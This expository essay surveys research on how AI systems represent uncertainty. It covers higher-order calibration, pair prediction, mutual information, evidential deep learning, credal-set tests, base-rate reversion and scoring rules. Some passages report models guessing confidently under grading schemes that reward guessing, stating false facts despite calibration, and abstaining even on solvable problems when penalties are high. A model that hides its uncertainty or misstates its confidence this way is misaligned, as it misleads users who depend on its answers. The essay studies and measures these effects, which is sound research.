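*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota et al., 2024) gives the example of a model that reads X-rays and sometimes reports a 50% probability that a bone needs a cast. The scans that get this figure might all be borderline, or half might clearly show that a cast is needed and half that it isn't, with the model unable to distinguish them. If one doctor labels each scan, half the labels are "cast" in either case. A second, independent doctor's label reveals the difference, because the two doctors agree on only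 half of the borderline scans but on all of the clear ones.

In *Experts Don't Cheat*, Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) train models to predict such pairs. They prove that if a model's predictions of pairs are calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, the variance those predictions imply equals the variance of the true chances among inputs the model treats alike.

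They compare the model to a student who peeks at someone else's answer. Peeking doesn't help a student who already knows the subject, so the change it makes to a model's prediction measures what the model didn't know. If $p(y)$ is the probability of answer $y$, and $p(y \mid y)$ is its probability after the model has seen one independent answer that was also $y$, the variance is

$$v = p(y)\,\big[\,p(y \mid y) - p(y)\,\big]$$

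For the untested coin this is 0.5 × (0.667 − 0.5), or 0.083, as in the table. When the variance is small, the true chance is usually close to the reported one. Among coins for which a calibrated model reports 0.5 with a variance of 0.0005 or less, at least 95% have a true chance of heads between 0.4 and 0.6.

Johnson and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 small photographs, each labelled by at least 50 people, by estimating what share of people chose each label. For an ensemble of eight ordinary networks, the average estimated variance was 0.014, but the squared error was 0.053. The researchers then made the task harder by adding classes and scrambling the centre of each image. The ensemble's error rose to 0.148 while its estimated variance stayed at 0.014, presumably because its members were making similar mistakes. For the better of two networks trained on pairs, the estimated variance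 was 0.054 and the error 0.052 on the original task, and 0.153 and 0.150 on the harder one. This network was as accurate as the ensemble on the original images.

The method also works when there are too many possible answers to list. The researchers trained a small language model on requests such as "Tell me about digit 24 of π", with answers drawn at random from true statements about the digit. Since many statements are true, a low probability for one of them doesn't indicate a mistake. The ratio $p(y)/p(y \mid y)$ is more informative. If the model is calibrated, the share of answers that could never be correct is at most 1 minus the average ratio. The share of false statements was usually slightly below this limit. But the ratio sometimes exceeded 1, which is impossible for a calibrated model. In rare cases it reached 10,000 or more, mostly when the first answer was garbled.

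### Higher-order calibration

More labels per input reveal more of the second-order distribution. Ahdritz and colleagues call a model higher-order calibrated if, among all inputs that get the same second-order distribution, the true chances follow exactly that distribution. In the X-ray example, such a model puts all its weight on 0.5 for the borderline scans, and half on 0 and half on 1 for the mixture of clear ones. Its estimate of known chance then equals the average entropy of the true distributions for the inputs that share a prediction. Unlike the usual guarantees for Bayesian methods, this doesn't require the true pattern to be among the model's hypotheses.

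With $k$ labels per input, a model can match the mean, the variance and the other moments up to the $k$-th. Two labels are enough to separate ignorance from known chance under the Brier score, but entropy requires more labels. The researchers first trained a network on single labels, then adjusted it with labels from the same photograph collection that Johnson and colleagues used. Its estimates of known chance kept getting more accurate as the number of labels per image rose well beyond two.

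The images for which the adjusted network's output indicated mostly ignorance tended to show objects at odd angles or closely cropped, though people could identify them easily. Images for which it indicated mostly known chance were often blurry or ambiguous. They also included a cat in someone's arms, which looks clear enough, but the people labelling it had disagreed.

The cat example shows a weakness in using labels to measure chance. When people disagree because they lack knowledge, the method treats their disagreement as known chance. If two doctors learned the same mistake, it treats their agreement as certainty. Many outcomes, such as whether a patient recovers, happen only once, so a second independent label is impossible. The number of examples needed can also grow very quickly with the number of labels per input.

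This approach also changes what ignorance means. A flat second-order distribution for an untested coin is higher-order calibrated only if the biases of the coins the system treats alike are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Most coins are nearly fair, so a calibrated system would report very little ignorance about an ordinary coin that nobody has tossed. That seems right for a system that has learned about coins in general, but it doesn't help a system that has no data yet or faces an object unlike any it has seen.

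### How far a probability moves

Another test is how much a probability changes with new evidence. The philosopher Brian Skyrms called a probability resilient if it stays nearly the same as evidence comes in, and James Joyce has connected this stability with the amount of evidence behind the probability. Suppose a coin lands heads ten times in a row. Under a flat prior, the probability of another head rises from 0.5 to 0.92. If 1,000 heads and 1,000 tails had already been recorded, the same ten heads would raise it only to 0.502.

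Resilience has the advantages of coming in degrees and not requiring a population of similar coins. But a probability can be resilient because of the prior, even when the system has seen little. Under the equal-sequence prior, observed flips never change the probability of heads on the next flip. The test therefore measures how much evidence a system behaves as if it had, which matches its actual evidence only if its prior was reasonable. The result also depends on what information arrives. Even for a fair coin, the probability of heads jumps to nearly 1 when a reliable witness reports that the coin landed heads.

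Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) try something similar in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, using language models that have had no special training for it. They contrast two openings about a Swedish lake. "Vänern is the largest lake in" has essentially one correct continuation, while "Vänern is" has many. For each of a few likely next words, they give the model the opening followed by that word, then the opening again on its own. They expected the model to copy the word it had just been shown if it lacked the fact, and to copy less readily if many words could correctly follow.

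To check this, they compared the 7-billion-parameter and 65-billion-parameter versions of the 2023 language model LLaMA. Where the small model was uncertain and the large one was confident, they counted the uncertainty as ignorance. The copying test did better than random guessing. Probes, simple classifiers that take a network's internal activity as input, did much better. More than 90% of the time, they ranked a word on which the large model was confident above one on which it wasn't. They gave each probe only words on which the small model had similar entropy, so it couldn't succeed just by measuring the small model's uncertainty. But the large model is ignorant of many things too, and the comparison counts ignorance the two models share as chance.

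### Conflict or ignorance

Researchers usually split the uncertainty in a second-order distribution with a formula from information theory. The entropy of the average prediction measures total uncertainty. The average entropy of the individual predictions measures known chance, and the difference between the two, called mutual information, measures ignorance:

$$H(\bar p) = \mathbb{E}[H(p)] + I$$

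For the untested coin with a flat prior, the formula divides the total of 1 bit into 0.72 bits of known chance and 0.28 bits of ignorance. The ignorance term is the mutual information, which equals the expected gain from one toss in Bernardo's method and reaches its maximum of 1 bit for the trick coin. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, object that a learner with no data should have the highest possible ignorance score, and that someone who has narrowed the bias to two values knows a good deal. They conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses rather than lack of knowledge.

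Mutual information also changes when it arguably shouldn't. It is about 0.039 bits if the bias is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, but about 0.044 bits if the range is 0.45 to 0.85. Both ranges have the same width, so they seem to represent equal knowledge of the bias.

Wimmer and colleagues found a similar problem in trained networks. As training data increase, an estimate of known chance should rise to the true value or stay level, since the randomness in the data doesn't change. In three of their four image experiments, the estimate started high and fell. When they shrank the images to 3 × 3 pixels, accuracy collapsed, but measured ignorance mostly stayed low and the estimate of known chance rose instead.

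The variance from pair prediction is 0.083 for the untested coin and 0.25 for the trick coin, so it ranks them in the same order as mutual information. This ranking is sensible for someone deciding whether to rely on a reported 0.5, who wants to know how far it may be from the true chance. The reported 0.5 is certainly off by 0.5 for the trick coin, and off by 0.25 on average for the untested coin. Someone asking how many possibilities a learner has ruled out would want the opposite ranking.

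### Reading a flat distribution as "no evidence"

Evidential deep learning, which Murat Sensoy and colleagues introduced in 2018, is meant to get a second-order distribution from a single network trained on ordinary data with one label per example. The network outputs the weights of a Dirichlet distribution, and any weight above 1 counts as evidence for that answer. When every weight is 1, there is no evidence, and the flat Dirichlet that results represents ignorance. With a large vocabulary, however, the flat Dirichlet implies that every token almost certainly has a low probability.

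More fundamentally, single labels can't determine the total weight. Weights of 1 and 1 predict heads with probability 0.5, as do weights of 1,000 and 1,000, so both fit a record of single tosses of different coins equally well. The amount of evidence the network outputs must then depend largely on how the designers set up the training penalty.

Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, build on earlier findings that the ignorance reported by evidential deep learning persists even with unlimited data, when it should disappear. They think the method is better understood as a detector of unfamiliar inputs, and that when it is useful in practice, it is useful despite measuring uncertainty poorly. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning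 Methods?*, similarly find that its measures of ignorance are relative rather than absolute. These measures might show that a network knows less about one image than another, but not how much it knows about either.

The photograph experiment by Johnson and colleagues supports these criticisms. They measured the average gap between a method's reported variance and its actual squared error. The gap was 0.377 for evidential deep learning, 0.039 for the ensemble and 0.009 for the better network trained on pairs.

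### Testing a credal set

A credal set should contain the true distribution, but we can't check this directly with only one label per input. *A Calibration Test for Evaluating Set-Based Epistemic Uncertainty Representations* (Jürgens, Mortier and colleagues, 2025) therefore tests a weaker condition, that some weighted mixture of the set's members is calibrated. This must be true if the set always contains the true distribution. The weights may differ between inputs, since different members may be better on different inputs.

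Their test trains a small network to choose the weights, then measures the mixture's calibration error on fresh data. Even a perfectly calibrated mixture shows some error in a finite sample, so the test also draws 100 sets of artificial labels from the mixture's own probabilities and measures the error on each. It rejects the credal set if the real error is larger than 95% of the simulated ones.

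They applied the test to sets of ten image classifiers, made in three ways with two network designs, and used two measures of calibration error, which gave 12 combinations for each task. The test rejected 4 of the 12 on a task with ten classes and 8 on a task with 100. On the 100-class task, it rejected all six combinations that used one error measure but only two of the six that used the other.

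A rejection means that the credal set misses the true distribution for at least some inputs, but passing shows much less. Jürgens and colleagues describe three equally common inputs, each of which always has its own label. A model that gives each label a probability of 1/3 for every input is perfectly calibrated, even though the correct label is always certain. A credal set containing only that uniform distribution would pass the test and never contain the true distribution. The vacuous set also passes, because it contains every distribution.

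### Questions with several right answers

Many methods for language models rely on answers that vary when the model is uncertain. This works reasonably well for questions with one correct answer, because any variation must then come from the model's lack of knowledge. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, examined what happens when several answers are correct. They defined a model's ignorance as the divergence between its output distribution $p$ and the true distribution $p^*$ over meanings:

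$$\text{KL}(p^* \,\|\, p) = \sum_k p^*_k \log \frac{p^*_k}{p_k}$$

If only one answer is correct, this is the model's log loss. An even spread over four answers then always gives 1.39, so high entropy guarantees high ignorance. That guarantee fails if several answers can be correct, because an even split between two answers might match the true distribution exactly, or only one of the two might be correct. Tomov and colleagues prove that every output distribution leaves this ambiguity, so no calculation from the output alone can resolve it.

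An ensemble doesn't solve the problem either. If three models are each certain of a different answer, their mutual information is as high as it can be. But if the three answers really are equally common, the average of the models is exactly right.

The researchers needed questions with known distributions of correct answers. They took 468 questions from the MAQA collection and 2,553 from AmbigQA, and counted how often Wikipedia mentions each answer together with the main words of the question. For example, one question asks for an essential component of the "fire triangle". The counts were 31 for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen, so the reference distribution was 0.35, 0.36 and 0.29. For comparison, the researchers used TriviaQA, whose questions each have one correct answer.

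The tests used six small open models from 2024 and 2025. Each score below is the probability that a method correctly ranks two questions by the model's ignorance, so 0.5 is chance. Iterative prompting, a method designed for questions with several answers, checks whether misleading text in the prompt changes the model's answer.

| Method | TriviaQA | MAQA | AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
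| Iterative prompting | 0.69–0.90 | 0.53–0.60 | 0.56–0.66 |
| Probes of internal activity | 0.65–0.80 | 0.56–0.65 | 0.56–0.62 |
| Mutual information of three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

Every method did much worse on questions with more than one correct answer, and several were hardly better than guessing. On the most ambiguous questions, many scores fell below 0.5. On those questions, high entropy was a sign that the model was close to the reference distribution.

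The size of the drop depends on treating Wikipedia counts as the truth. A model that always answered "heat" to the fire question would be right every time, but it would score as extremely ignorant on this measure because it gives fuel and oxygen no probability. Tomov and colleagues found that counts from other large text collections mostly agreed with Wikipedia's, and they argue that a model should match the frequencies in its training data. They acknowledge that nobody has shown language models approach these frequencies as data increase. The poor scores may therefore partly reflect the choice of reference. The proof about output distributions doesn't depend on that choice, and it gives a good reason to train models on several answers per question, as the researchers suggest.

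### A disputed distinction

Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, argue that a strict division between known chance and ignorance doesn't suit chatbots, partly because researchers define the terms in incompatible ways. For the trick coin, one of their examples, ignorance is at its maximum if it is defined by disagreement, but close to its minimum if it is defined by how many hypotheses remain, because only two are left. Other researchers measure ignorance by how far an input is from the training data, so their answer depends on what data the learner has seen.

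Researchers also disagree about what counts as known chance. Suppose someone fits a straight line to data that follow a curve. More data won't remove the resulting error, so some researchers count it as known chance. Others call it ignorance because a more flexible model would remove it. Estimates of known chance and ignorance can also be hard to separate in practice. Kirchhof and colleagues cite experiments by Bálint Mucsányi and others in which the two estimates had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999 across many methods.

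Conversation also makes ignorance harder to tell apart from known chance. If a user asks when the first Harry Potter film came out, the answer depends on the country. Even a perfectly informed chatbot can't tell from the question alone which date the user wants, so the uncertainty looks like known chance. But the chatbot can reduce the uncertainty by asking, which makes it ignorance. Kirchhof and colleagues conclude that the label depends on whether the chatbot will still ask questions.

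This is a good objection to treating the distinction as a fixed property of a question, but it is weaker against a distinction relative to specified information. Suppose many users send the same question, some from countries with one release date and some from countries with another. For that wording alone, the share who want each date is a definite frequency, and pairs of independent answers could in principle show whether a model has learned it. If the user names a country, the input changes, and so does the frequency. Kirchhof and colleagues themselves accept that the two terms remain useful in training, for example in choosing which examples to label next, if researchers say exactly what they mean by them.

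For a chatbot in a conversation, it matters more which action would reduce the uncertainty. If it gives two dates a probability of 0.5 each because it doesn't know the user's country, it should ask which country they are in. If it knows the country but not the date, it should look the date up rather than waste the user's time by asking.

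## What trained neural networks output when they lack knowledge

When a query gives a neural network no useful information, the output depends on the architecture, the training labels and the penalties for mistakes during training, and nothing in the network's design makes it spread probability evenly.

### Before training

An untrained network has random weights and has learned nothing about its task, yet it often favours some classes over others. In *Initial Guessing Bias* (2024), Francazi, Lucchi and Baity-Jesi passed photographs of cats and dogs through small untrained networks. One design usually put about half of the photographs in each class, while another usually put nearly all of them in a single class.

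The main cause is the activation function, which each unit in a network applies before passing on its result. The biased design used ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so the values it passes on have a positive average. Each class's score is a randomly weighted sum of these values, so part of it hardly changes from one photograph to the next. Suppose that part is 1.2 for dogs and 0.3 for cats, and individual photographs shift each score by at most 0.2. The network then classifies every photograph as a dog. The unbiased design used tanh, whose values average about zero, which removes that part of the score. Adding layers strengthens an existing bias but doesn't create one.

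Francazi and colleagues mainly count how many inputs the network assigns to each class, and that count can be lopsided even when the probabilities are nearly equal. Scores of 1.2 and 0.3 give probabilities of 0.71 and 0.29. If all the scores were ten times smaller, the network would still classify every photograph as a dog, but the probabilities would be 0.52 and 0.48. Initial guessing bias is therefore compatible with the nearly uniform starting outputs that Löhr and colleagues described. Other networks start far from uniform. *Effects of Initialization Biases on Deep Neural Network Training Dynamics* (Pellegrino, Szczecina and Fieguth, 2025) reports that an untrained ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, gave one of ten classes an average probability close to 1.

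Engineers can reduce the bias by choosing suitable normalisation layers, which rescale the values inside a network and often re-centre them. Francazi, Lucchi and colleagues (2026), in *Where You Place the Norm Matters*, found that untrained networks were consistently neutral when normalisation came after the activation function, but often strongly biased when it came before.

A biased network favours a class that varies at random with its starting weights. The average output over many such networks is therefore uniform, even if each network gives nearly all the probability to one class. Similarly, the trick coin has a 0.5 probability of heads before the first toss, though it always lands the same way.

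Training soon removes most of this bias. In Pellegrino and colleagues' experiment, the average probabilities all moved to about 0.1 during the first pass through the data. The ten classes were equally common, so 0.1 was both the uniform value and the base rate. Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024), in *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, show that networks learn the base rate rather than the uniform value. Early in training, the networks match the overall distribution of labels while ignoring the input, and people learning a similar task did the same.

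### Reverting to the best constant guess

Trained networks often return to this early behaviour when an input is unfamiliar. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) compared networks' outputs with the best constant guess, the single output that would give the lowest average training penalty if a network had to ignore its input. For an ordinary classifier, this guess gives each label a probability equal to its base rate in the training data.

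Researchers trained networks on eight datasets and tested them on inputs such as corrupted photographs, sketches, skin images from other countries and reviews by new customers. To measure how unfamiliar these inputs were, they trained a simple classifier to tell them from the training data. The more easily the classifier could separate the two, the closer the network's outputs tended to be to the best constant guess.

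When the classes are equally common, the base rate is a uniform distribution, so this result can't distinguish the two, but two other tasks are more informative. In one, networks estimated a quantity and gave a margin of error. The best constant guess for this task is the average training value with a wide margin, and the networks' margins did widen on unfamiliar inputs. In the other, networks predicted the reward for choosing each of ten classes or abstaining, where a right answer earned 1, a wrong answer earned −4 and abstaining earned 0. Always choosing the same class earns 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4, or −3.5, on average. As images became noisier, the predictions moved towards −3.5 for every class and 0 for abstaining, so a system that chose the highest predicted reward abstained more often. A standard classifier never abstained, because nothing in its training favoured abstaining.

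The customer review test probably exaggerates the effect, because the researchers kept only new reviews that the network had misclassified, and networks are often less confident about those anyway.

Kang and colleagues also examined why networks revert. Each layer multiplies its input by learned weights and adds constants called bias terms. Training makes the weights respond strongly to a few combinations of features common in the training data. Unfamiliar inputs mostly lack these combinations, so their signal weakens from layer to layer until the bias terms largely determine the output. When the researchers set the signal in a late layer to zero, the output was close to the best constant guess.

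The earlier classifier was trained on photographs that were 90% cats. Its bias terms might favour cats by 2.2 points, which alone gives a 0.9 probability of a cat. A clear photograph of a dog might add 4 points to the dog score and raise the probability of a dog to 0.86. If a dark photograph of the same dog adds only 0.4 points, the probability of a dog is 0.14, not far above the base rate of 0.1.

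It is less clear why the bias terms should match the base rates. In a simplified network, Kang and colleagues proved that the final bias term depends only on the training examples closest to the boundary between the classes. It therefore reflects the base rate only if those examples have roughly the same mix of labels as the full dataset.

### When outputs move the other way

Reversion also has exceptions, because an input can be very unlike the training data and still contain something the network responds to. Adversarial images, which are altered slightly to mislead a network, produced a stronger signal than ordinary images and moved the outputs further from the base rate. A network that estimated people's ages reverted when the photographs were blurred, but gave higher ages when they were speckled with noise. The researchers suspect it had learned to treat rough texture as a sign of wrinkles.

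*Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) discusses a result by Matthias Hein and others that ReLU networks can be arbitrarily confident far from their training data. Beyond the outermost training examples, the network's scores change linearly, so the gap between two scores can keep growing. A gap of 2 gives the leading class a probability of 0.88, a gap of 4 gives 0.98, and a gap of 8 gives 0.9997.

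Rocha and colleagues reconcile the two findings by saying that networks with unbounded numerical outputs and no normalisation tend to diverge, while classifiers and networks with many inputs tend to settle on a constant. In their own experiment, a small network learned to square numbers between −3 and 3. Given 200, it returned about 1,100 instead of 40,000. They explain the result for classifiers by saying that a softmax output can't diverge because it has to stay between 0 and 1. This explanation is incomplete, because an output of 0.9997 is within that range but far from most base rates. The strength of the signal seems to matter more, and there is not yet a reliable way to predict it for a new kind of input.

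They also suggest that settling on a constant may be more dangerous than diverging, because people are less likely to question a plausible average than an absurd number. This worry is reasonable for a network that outputs only an estimate, but weaker for one that also widens its margin of error.

### Unfamiliar questions

Language models also learn base rates first. In *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues trained small models on invented biographies that gave each person's birthplace, employer and other details. The models began by learning how common each answer was. If a tenth of the people were born in Cairo, a model at this stage would give Cairo a probability of about 0.1 as anyone's birthplace. Performance then stayed level for a while before the models began to learn facts about individuals.

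As soon as they did, they also started making confident mistakes about people who weren't in the training data. They were less confident about these people than about those they had seen, but their predictions no longer matched the base rates, which had been the best available answer. This may be because an unfamiliar name is made up of familiar parts, so its signal doesn't fade as a corrupted photograph's does.

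Fine-tuning, further training that prepares a language model for a particular use, can change the default again. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on four-option questions. They counted a question as unfamiliar if the original model gave its correct answer a low probability. In one training set, the target answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In the other, only the targets for familiar questions were spread this way, and the targets for unfamiliar questions were half B and half C.

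Both trained versions of Llama 2 gave the correct letter the highest probability on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the version trained on answers spread evenly across the four letters approached a probability of 0.25 for each, while the other approached 0.5 for B and 0.5 for C. Because both started from the same model, a difference in knowledge can't explain their different outputs.

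The model's outputs approached the base rate among the examples it couldn't answer from its existing knowledge, not the overall base rate. If half of the training examples were unfamiliar, the overall rates would have been 37.5% for B and 12.5% for A. This result makes sense because, on unfamiliar examples, the model could reduce its training penalty only by learning a good blind guess.

The same pattern appeared with open questions. A model trained on unfamiliar examples labelled "I don't know" gave that reply more often as test questions became less familiar. A model trained with the same number of these labels, assigned without regard to familiarity, gave the reply about equally often to familiar and unfamiliar questions.

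They then trained models with rewards, giving 2 for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one. The expected reward for a blind guess among four options is

$$\frac{1}{4} \times 2 + \frac{3}{4} \times (-3) = -1.75$$

When abstaining earned −3, the same as a wrong answer, guessing scored 1.25 points higher on average, and the model increasingly guessed on unfamiliar questions. When abstaining earned 0, guessing scored 1.75 points lower on average, and the model increasingly abstained. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that ordinary training and most benchmarks resemble the case that favours guessing.

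The closest recent counterpart, *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), supports the influence of rewards, but its result is less clear-cut. In its experiment, Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from 2024, was trained on problems with numerical answers. A right answer earned 1, "I don't know" earned 0, and the penalty for a wrong answer varied between runs. Below a critical penalty, the model answered almost everything, including most of the problems on which its success rate was so low that abstaining would have earned more on average. At four times the critical penalty, it abstained on at least 99% of problems, including every one it had solved in all eight attempts before this training. Its abstentions therefore mostly reflected the penalty and were very weak evidence of what it knew.

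*KARL* (2026) reports a similar collapse when a right answer earns 1, abstaining 0 and a wrong answer −1. Once the model abstains in every sampled response to a question, all the responses earn the same reward, so training can't favor one over another. Larger models or better training methods may avoid this, but a suitable reward alone doesn't ensure that a model abstains on the right questions.

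### Options that are equally likely

When a prompt states that the outcomes are equally likely, the correct output is clearly an equal probability for each. *Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models* (Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues, 2024) tested models on such prompts and recorded the probability of each outcome as the next word. The latest version covers ten open models from 2024 and 2025. All ten favoured option A, which came first. Llama 3.3 70B was the closest to even, and Gemma 3 27B was the furthest.

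| Number of options | Correct probability of A | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| 6 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.79 |

With two options, Gemma's output had an entropy of only 0.08 bits, so by that measure the model appeared almost sure of the outcome. Yet the models generally did well on multiple-choice questions about the probabilities in such scenarios. The wording of the options also affected the output. One Mistral model favoured whichever of "Heads" and "Tails" came first, but the order of the options didn't fully explain its preference for "Left" over "Right".

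These prompts describe events with known probabilities, so they don't test ignorance directly. *CARTE* (2026), a multiple-choice test of knowledge about France, tests it more directly. The strongest preferences for particular answer letters appeared in models that scored no better than chance and in models without instruction training. Claire-7B mostly chose D, CroissantLLM Chat chose C, and Luciole-1B chose B.

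A lopsided set of choices may come from nearly even probabilities. A model that always picked its most likely answer would choose D every time, even if it gave D a probability of 0.26 and the other letters slightly less. Some of the preference also came from the format, since a few worked examples in the prompt removed most of it in the models without instruction training, except those that scored at chance.

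Uneven training data could add to such preferences. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) finds that when language models write multiple-choice questions, they rarely make D the correct answer. A model fine-tuned on those questions might learn to avoid D whenever it had to guess.

### Expressions of doubt

A language model can also express uncertainty in words, but the words may reflect the style of its training text. In *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026) trained a small model entirely on Classical Chinese, with no later training in how to answer questions. Phrases such as "not known" and "never heard of" appeared in 8.3% of its replies to familiar kinds of question but only 3.5% of its replies to unfamiliar ones.

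The researchers attribute this to a convention in the source texts, where officials often say "this foolish minister does not know" before giving a detailed answer. The model reproduced the formula when a question resembled those texts. On other questions it had no such pattern to follow and usually made up an answer without hedging. The evidence for this difference is only suggestive, because the seven measurements came from successive stages of a single training run.

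The model's probabilities were more informative than its words. Perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns a text lower probability, averaged 31 for 92 real historical events, 75 for invented ones and 133 for real people doing invented things, such as a poet presenting the art of flying. But it averaged 229 for general prompts in ordinary Classical Chinese. Perplexity can therefore help to compare similar statements, but a low value doesn't show that a statement is true or that the model knows about its subject.

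The same researchers tested seven English and Japanese models that also had no training in expressing doubt. All but the two smallest Japanese models distinguished real from invented history, but none reliably put its uncertainty into words. Chen and colleagues conclude that expressing uncertainty requires explicit training, which fits the Llama 2 experiment, where labeling unfamiliar questions "I don't know" succeeded.

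### The base rate as a baseline

A uniform output is neither necessary nor sufficient for ignorance. On unfamiliar questions, Llama 2 could split its output between B and C instead of spreading it evenly across all the options. When a prompt described a single roll of a fair die, Llama 3.3 gave the six faces nearly equal probabilities, as a well-informed forecaster would.

The base rate is a better default for a trained classifier when new cases come from the same source as its training data. It is the best report for someone who can't see the input, and the next section uses scoring to explain why. It also avoids the problem with Keynes's lists. If 20% of visitors come from Ireland and 30% from Great Britain, then 50% come from the British Isles, and combining the two doesn't change the share from France.

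A base rate has to be estimated from data, so a system without data can't use one in place of a prior. The rate also depends on which cases we count. Suppose 1% of the scans in a hospital's records show a tumour, and a classifier receives a scan too blurred to read. Reporting 1% is sensible if blurring happens at random. But if very ill patients find it harder to lie still, tumours will be more common among blurred scans, and 1% will be too low. The Llama 2 experiment suggests that a network can learn the rate for cases it can't read, but only if its training data include enough labelled examples of them.

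The training data may also have the wrong proportions. Developers often balance the classes so that a network sees enough rare cases. If they trained the classifier on equal numbers of scans with and without tumours, its default for a blurred scan could be 50%, regardless of how common tumours are among patients.

Like the diagnostic program's 50% at the start, even the right base rate doesn't show how much information it is based on. A doctor who sees 1% can't tell whether the scan was clear or needs repeating.

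## How to judge whether an AI system's uncertainty is honest

The doctor needs to know what a reported 1% should match before deciding whether it is honest. Suppose a language model names the deepest point of a little-known lake and reports 90% confidence. If it gives the same answer in only six of ten fresh attempts, the 90% doesn't match its internal state. The figure might still match observed frequencies, if nine in ten of the answers the model labels "90%" are right. If the model's only source was one unreliable web page, the 90% doesn't match the evidence, even if the answer is correct.

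We usually call people honest when their words match what they think, so an honest person can be badly wrong. Someone who relies on an AI system probably cares more about whether its stated probabilities match how often it is right, because a sincere 90% is little help if only half the answers are correct. Matching the evidence is the hardest standard to test, because nobody has a full record of what a large model learned from its training text, and people disagree about which probabilities a given body of evidence supports. Most of the dispute about ignorance concerns this standard. A probability of 0.5 for an untested coin can match both a model's internal state and the results of many such coins, but a defender of credal sets will still say that the evidence doesn't support it.

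OpenAI's guidance doesn't settle which standard to use. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company specifies only a ranking, in which a correct answer is better than declining to answer, and declining is better than a wrong answer. The ranking doesn't cover stated confidence or determine when a model should answer. If a correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, the ranking allows declining to be worth either 0.1 or 0.9. A model should answer when it is more than 10% sure in the first case, but only when it is more than 90% sure in the second.

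### What calibration leaves out

A system can be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing true claims from false ones. Suppose 30% of a large set of claims are true. A system that reports 30% for every claim is perfectly calibrated. One that reports 50% for every claim is no better at distinguishing true claims from false ones, and it is also off by 20 percentage points.

The Brier score penalises both systems for this. For a true-or-false claim, we need to count the squared gap for only one of the two outcomes, which gives half the earlier version's total. If the chance of truth is $p$ and the report is $q$, the expected penalty is

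$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

The forecaster's report $q$ affects only the last term, which is zero when $q = p$ and positive otherwise. A forecaster who believes the chance is $p$ therefore expects to do best by reporting $p$, which makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule. Log loss has the same property. For someone who can't see the input, the best report is the base rate. They can't tell the cases apart, so they have to give them all the same $q$, and by the same formula the average penalty is lowest when $q$ equals the share of claims that are true.

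| Report | Calibration error | Average Brier penalty | How often a true claim ranks above a false one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% for every claim | 0 | 0.21 | 50% |
| 50% for every claim | 20 points | 0.25 | 50% |
| 80% for a third of the claims, 5% for the rest | 0 | 0.085 | 90% |

The last row assumes that 80% and 5% are the correct frequencies for those groups, and the last column counts ties as half. This system and the one that always reports 30% are equally well calibrated, but they differ on the other two measures.

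In practice, calibration and ranking can favour different methods. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, measured both for a range of models. To turn phrases such as "I'm fairly sure" into numbers, they trained a small model on people's ratings of such phrases. They then grouped answers by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy. These are their results for GPT-5 mini on difficult factual questions:

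| Source of the confidence figure | Average gap | Right answer ranked above a wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of an ordinary answer | 48 points | 76% |
| Wording when told to hedge if unsure | 34 points | 81% |
| A number the model states | 29 points | 81% |
| Agreement in meaning between repeated answers | 26 points | 73% |

Of the four methods, agreement between repeated answers was the best calibrated but the worst at separating right answers from wrong ones. Anyone choosing a method therefore has to decide whether they need accurate percentages or a reliable ranking of answers.

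A model can satisfy some weak forms of calibration without knowing anything. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* uses one of these in a proof. It considers only the responses to which the model gives a probability above some threshold, and compares the total probability the model gives them with their true total. A uniform distribution over all plausible responses passes without any knowledge of the language, because no response reaches the threshold and both totals are zero.

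A model's output distribution can be well calibrated while its answers hide uncertainty from the user. If a model doesn't know someone's birthday, it may be right to give each of the 365 dates the same probability. But if it then samples one date and states it as fact, it will be wrong 364 times out of 365. In a simplified setting, Kalai and colleagues prove that a calibrated model that has had only its initial training makes false statements at a rate at least close to the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training data. If that share is 20% for birthdays, about 20% or more of its statements about birthdays should be false. A chatbot that replied "I don't know" instead would be more honest with the user, though it would no longer predict text in a calibrated way.

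### Why grading can reward guessing

Most tests of language models give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with a 25% chance of being right then earns 0.25 points on average, so abstaining is never the best choice. Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed in 2025, nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave partial credit.

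They propose choosing a confidence threshold $t$, giving 0 points for abstaining and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. A model whose answer has probability $p$ of being right then expects

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

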